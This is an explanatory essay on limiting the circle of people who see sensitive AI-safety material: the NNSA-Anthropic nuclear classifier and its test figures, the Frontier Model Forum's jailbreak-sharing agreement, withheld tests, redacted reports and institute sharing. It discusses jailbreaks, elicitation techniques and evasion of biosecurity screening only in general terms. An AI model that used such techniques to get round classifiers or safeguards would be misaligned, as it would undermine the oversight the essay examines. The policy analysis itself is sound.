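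The team has since used the programme again. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched software would still recognise redesigned proteins if a customer ordered the DNA in short pieces. Two of the four programs did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper reports these results in full, but readers must request the underlying data from IBBIS. It also cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins so that the experimenters could test the danger without making a toxin, much as physicists tested their warhead comparisons on metal cubes. The study suggested that current AI tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software while keeping the protein functional.

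IBBIS distributes only data and code. A biologist who obtains them won't learn from the original team which predictions to distrust unless she talks to its members.

### Other ways to limit the circle

AI companies and governments have developed several other arrangements. They differ most in whether the people involved exchange only documents or also work together.

| Arrangement | Who sees the sensitive part? | What rule applies? | What do the others get? |
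|---|---|---|---|
| Government help with a classifier | Government weapons experts | Classification rules | The company gets a list of warning signs and repeated feedback |
| Agreement between AI companies | Six member companies | A voluntary agreement on subjects and uses | Members get documents and examples of attacks, with some contact between specialists |
| Withheld test questions | People who write and run the test | The owner's decision | The public gets a score |
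| Redacted risk report | The company and anyone it admits | In California, a law for large developers | The public gets an edited document |
| Evaluators inside a company | The evaluators | Terms agreed with the company | The public gets whatever the evaluators may report |
| Network of government AI institutes | Institutes that receive the material | Each institute's judgement | Members get mostly documents, and skill if their staff work together |

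### A classifier built around a secret

A private company cannot easily test whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because its staff don't know them. In April 2024 Anthropic began working on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. For a year NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a classifier.

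The NNSA and Anthropic also had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets. The NNSA could not reveal what it knew about weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the agency, generated hundreds of artificial ones and ran them through the classifier. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic improved it, and they repeated the process.

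The engineers could learn more from the agency's corrections than from the list. Like negative guidance, the corrections showed them where they had gone wrong without explaining the physics. After several rounds, an engineer might have a feel for borderline cases that the list does not describe. The corrections could also have revealed something about the secrets, since an engineer surprised to see an innocent-looking prompt marked as dangerous might ask what makes it so.

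Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August and gave the classifier's accuracy as 96 per cent. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent. These figures are consistent only if about 73 per cent of the prompts were dangerous (0.73 × 94.8 + 0.27 × 100 = 96.2).

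The set therefore contained few harmless prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts, which would mean about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag almost 4 per cent of such prompts in general, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent, so that rate would produce many more false alarms than genuine warnings.

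The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East, but a further step that summarised several flagged conversations together classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many real attempts the classifier misses.

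Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other AI developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. A developer that learned the approach would still need the agency's list and corrections.

### Six competitors and their weaknesses

The Forum already had a channel for such material. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about some findings that a member was publishing,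 such as several jailbreaks Anthropic had discovered.

By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company that learns of a new jailbreak may use it to improve its defences, test its models or generate training data that closes a known gap. The Forum also set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, because rivals who exchange information can otherwise be accused of colluding.

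A limit on how information is used is hard to enforce once someone knows it. An engineer who learns why a rival's model fails may later choose a better way to train her own, and she may not remember where the idea came from. The Forum reduces this problem by keeping the subjects narrow, but doesn't eliminate it, because some knowledge that makes models safer also makes them more capable. Cooperation on safety between rival states has the same problem.

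The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to produce test datasets and guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions. Most of this is explicit knowledge, but the Forum also says that the agreement brings together the teams who build the defences, so they may pick up some of one another's skill.

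The agreement is not public. The Forum says sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no example that an outsider could check. A useful example would be how many jailbreaks one company had reported and how many of the other companies had blocked them within a month.

Companies outside the Forum, including Chinese developers, do not receive the warnings. The Forum plans to let other leading AI companies take part and to explore sharing with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

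The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part obliges them to file official incident reports with regulators. This is reasonable for near misses, which a company might otherwise keep to itself. But the argument also serves the interests of the companies that wrote it, and it would be a poor reason to keep a serious incident from the authorities. The Forum accepts that separate reporting rules should cover serious incidents.

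### Scores without questions, reports without details

Withholding test questions keeps hazardous details away from readers and out of models' training data. OpenAI does this with its 60-question test of unpublished laboratory know-how.

A withheld test is easiest to keep secret if its owner tests only its own models. To test another company's model, the owner has to either send the questions to that company's computers and trust it not to keep them, or obtain a copy of the model, which requires the company to trust the owner with it.

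An outsider who sees only a score cannot tell whether the questions are hard, relevant or even correct. The developer can show a small random sample to an independent expert. If six questions in a 60-question test were faulty, an expert who saw 20 of them would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one bad question. The other 40 would remain secret, and the developer could replace the 20 afterwards.

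Redacted risk reports pose a similar problem, because an omitted passage may contain the evidence on which the conclusion depends. California requires companies to describe what they remove, so readers learn what kind of evidence is missing but not how strong it is. A company can also let an outside reviewer read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the missing passages support the conclusion. Because the reviewer receives only documents, she can check whether the reasoning is sound but not whether the testers were good at getting the model to show what it could do.

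Outside evaluators who work alongside a company's testers can judge their work by seeing which low scores they distrust, how many approaches they try before giving up, and what they leave out of the final report. The Glasgow physicists judged the Moscow group in the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside their companies.

This arrangement conveys the most tacit knowledge, so it is also the most likely to reveal more than the company intended. A contract can forbid an evaluator to take documents to her next employer, but she will still take her skill. Evaluators who work beside the same people for months may also become reluctant to embarrass them, particularly if the company can end the arrangement. To be useful to the public, evaluators need the right to publish their overall verdict without the company's approval. The company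 could still ask them to remove the kinds of detail that both sides had agreed beforehand to withhold.

### Sharing between government institutes

Members of an international network of AI safety institutes agreed to share findings, test results and tools "as appropriate". The British and American institutes had better access to leading developers than most other members. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tried to make "as appropriate" more specific by asking whether each kind of information might be proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable or more dangerous systems.

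She would share low-risk material by default, including testing standards, definitions of incidents, general testing software and lessons about running an institute. She would normally withhold company secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies and test results for unreleased models, though an institute might share some of these with one trusted ally. She would decide case by case on material that falls between these groups, such as early research, forecasts and test results for released models.

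Besides security, an institute has to consider how companies will react. If it passes on a developer's confidential information, the developer may stop sharing such information, and an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation would then have less to share with anyone.

Detailed test methods are among the hardest cases because they include elicitation techniques. Other institutes need to elicit well to get reliable results, but a leaked technique would work as well for a criminal as for a tester, and it might keep working on later models.

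Elicitation also depends partly on tacit knowledge. Written instructions may include the prompts that worked but not how the tester knew that a model could do better. An institute that sent its partner only the instructions might create most of the risk of a leak without giving the partner enough skill to use them well. A visit would teach more, but even between allies it would raise the problem that weapons laboratories faced with their complex safety devices.

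Two institutes could reduce the problem by practising together on something harmless, such as drawing out a model's full ability at an obscure programming language. Each could then apply the skill to dangerous subjects on its own. It is uncertain how well the skill would carry over, because a tester of biological abilities also has to recognise a good biological answer. For dangerous subjects, the better-equipped institute could instead run the test and send its partner the result, which the partner would have to trust. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even joint tests of chemical, biological or nuclear abilities could leak information important to national security.

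### Leaks and missed errors

Everyone who receives a secret can leak it, but a small group may overlook a mistake that a larger one would have caught. For example, each member of a group might have a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the material and a 20 per cent chance of spotting a serious error in it.

| Members | Chance that somebody spots the error | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
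| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 40 | More than 99.9% | 33% |

With these invented figures, going from five members to ten helps a lot, while going from 20 to 40 adds risk and almost no benefit. The table is based on the assumption that members judge independently, but ten people from the same department might catch no more errors than three would. It is therefore often better to add one person with a different background than several more colleagues.

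The risk of a leak also grows with time. Even the group of five would have about a 39 per cent chance of a leak within ten years. A programme that keeps material permanently therefore cannot count on it staying secret, which is a good reason for IBBIS's provision to declassify. Such a programme could also ask users to delete their copies, or let them run the code on its own computers instead of sending it to them.

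Agreement within a group can be dangerous even if nothing leaks. Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything may end up with a "monoculture", where all of them use the same methods and miss the same faults. She adds that an institute may find it harder to correct a strategy after persuading others to adopt it. The institutes could guard against this by having two teams test the same model separately before comparing results.

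### Who gets in

Committees that vet strangers tend to favour well-known institutions, and they may exclude the researcher who would have found an error. IBBIS gives reasons when it rejects applicants, which helps those who apply but not those who never apply because they assume they have no chance.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting banks' "know your customer" rules to biological AI. Banks check who a customer is and then watch for suspicious transactions. A committee could similarly consider a user's conduct as well as her position, so it could give access to someone less well known and withdraw it if she misused it. This is practical for a tool that runs on its owner's computers, where the owner can see each request. It is much less useful for a dataset that the user has already downloaded.

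*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) draws on interviews with experts to propose limits on who may use these tools. Some companies already have programmes for trusted users, and NTI's *Risky Business* mentions OpenAI's for its model GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's for Claude Science. Universities also have some experience of vetting, since national rules may require academics to check foreign collaborators against lists of sanctioned people and institutions. Such a list can identify someone a government has already decided to exclude, but it is no help in assessing an unknown applicant.

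Without vetted access, the most hazardous material would often be kept completely secret, which would exclude even more people. This is the best answer to the charge that vetting is unfair, but it holds only if the committee restricts nothing that would have been safe to publish. A convenient system of vetted access could tempt authors to restrict more than they would otherwise have withheld, because doing so would seem to do little harm to science.

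### Believing what one cannot see

People outside the group have to take somebody's word that a classifier works, that the companies have fixed a jailbreak or that a redacted report reaches the right conclusion. They can at least ask whether that person would gain from a favourable answer. The NNSA had no product to sell when it checked Anthropic's labels, although Anthropic wrote most of the test prompts. In the Forum, the companies that benefit from a good reputation also decide what to report about their own progress.

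The public relies on safety inspectors who see confidential designs for aircraft and power stations, as defenders of limited sharing can fairly point out. But inspectors are most useful when they can choose what to examine and when someone else can act on a bad report. When an AI company selects the documents, appoints the reviewer and approves the published summary, outsiders have much weaker grounds for confidence, even if the reviewer is honest and the summary is true.
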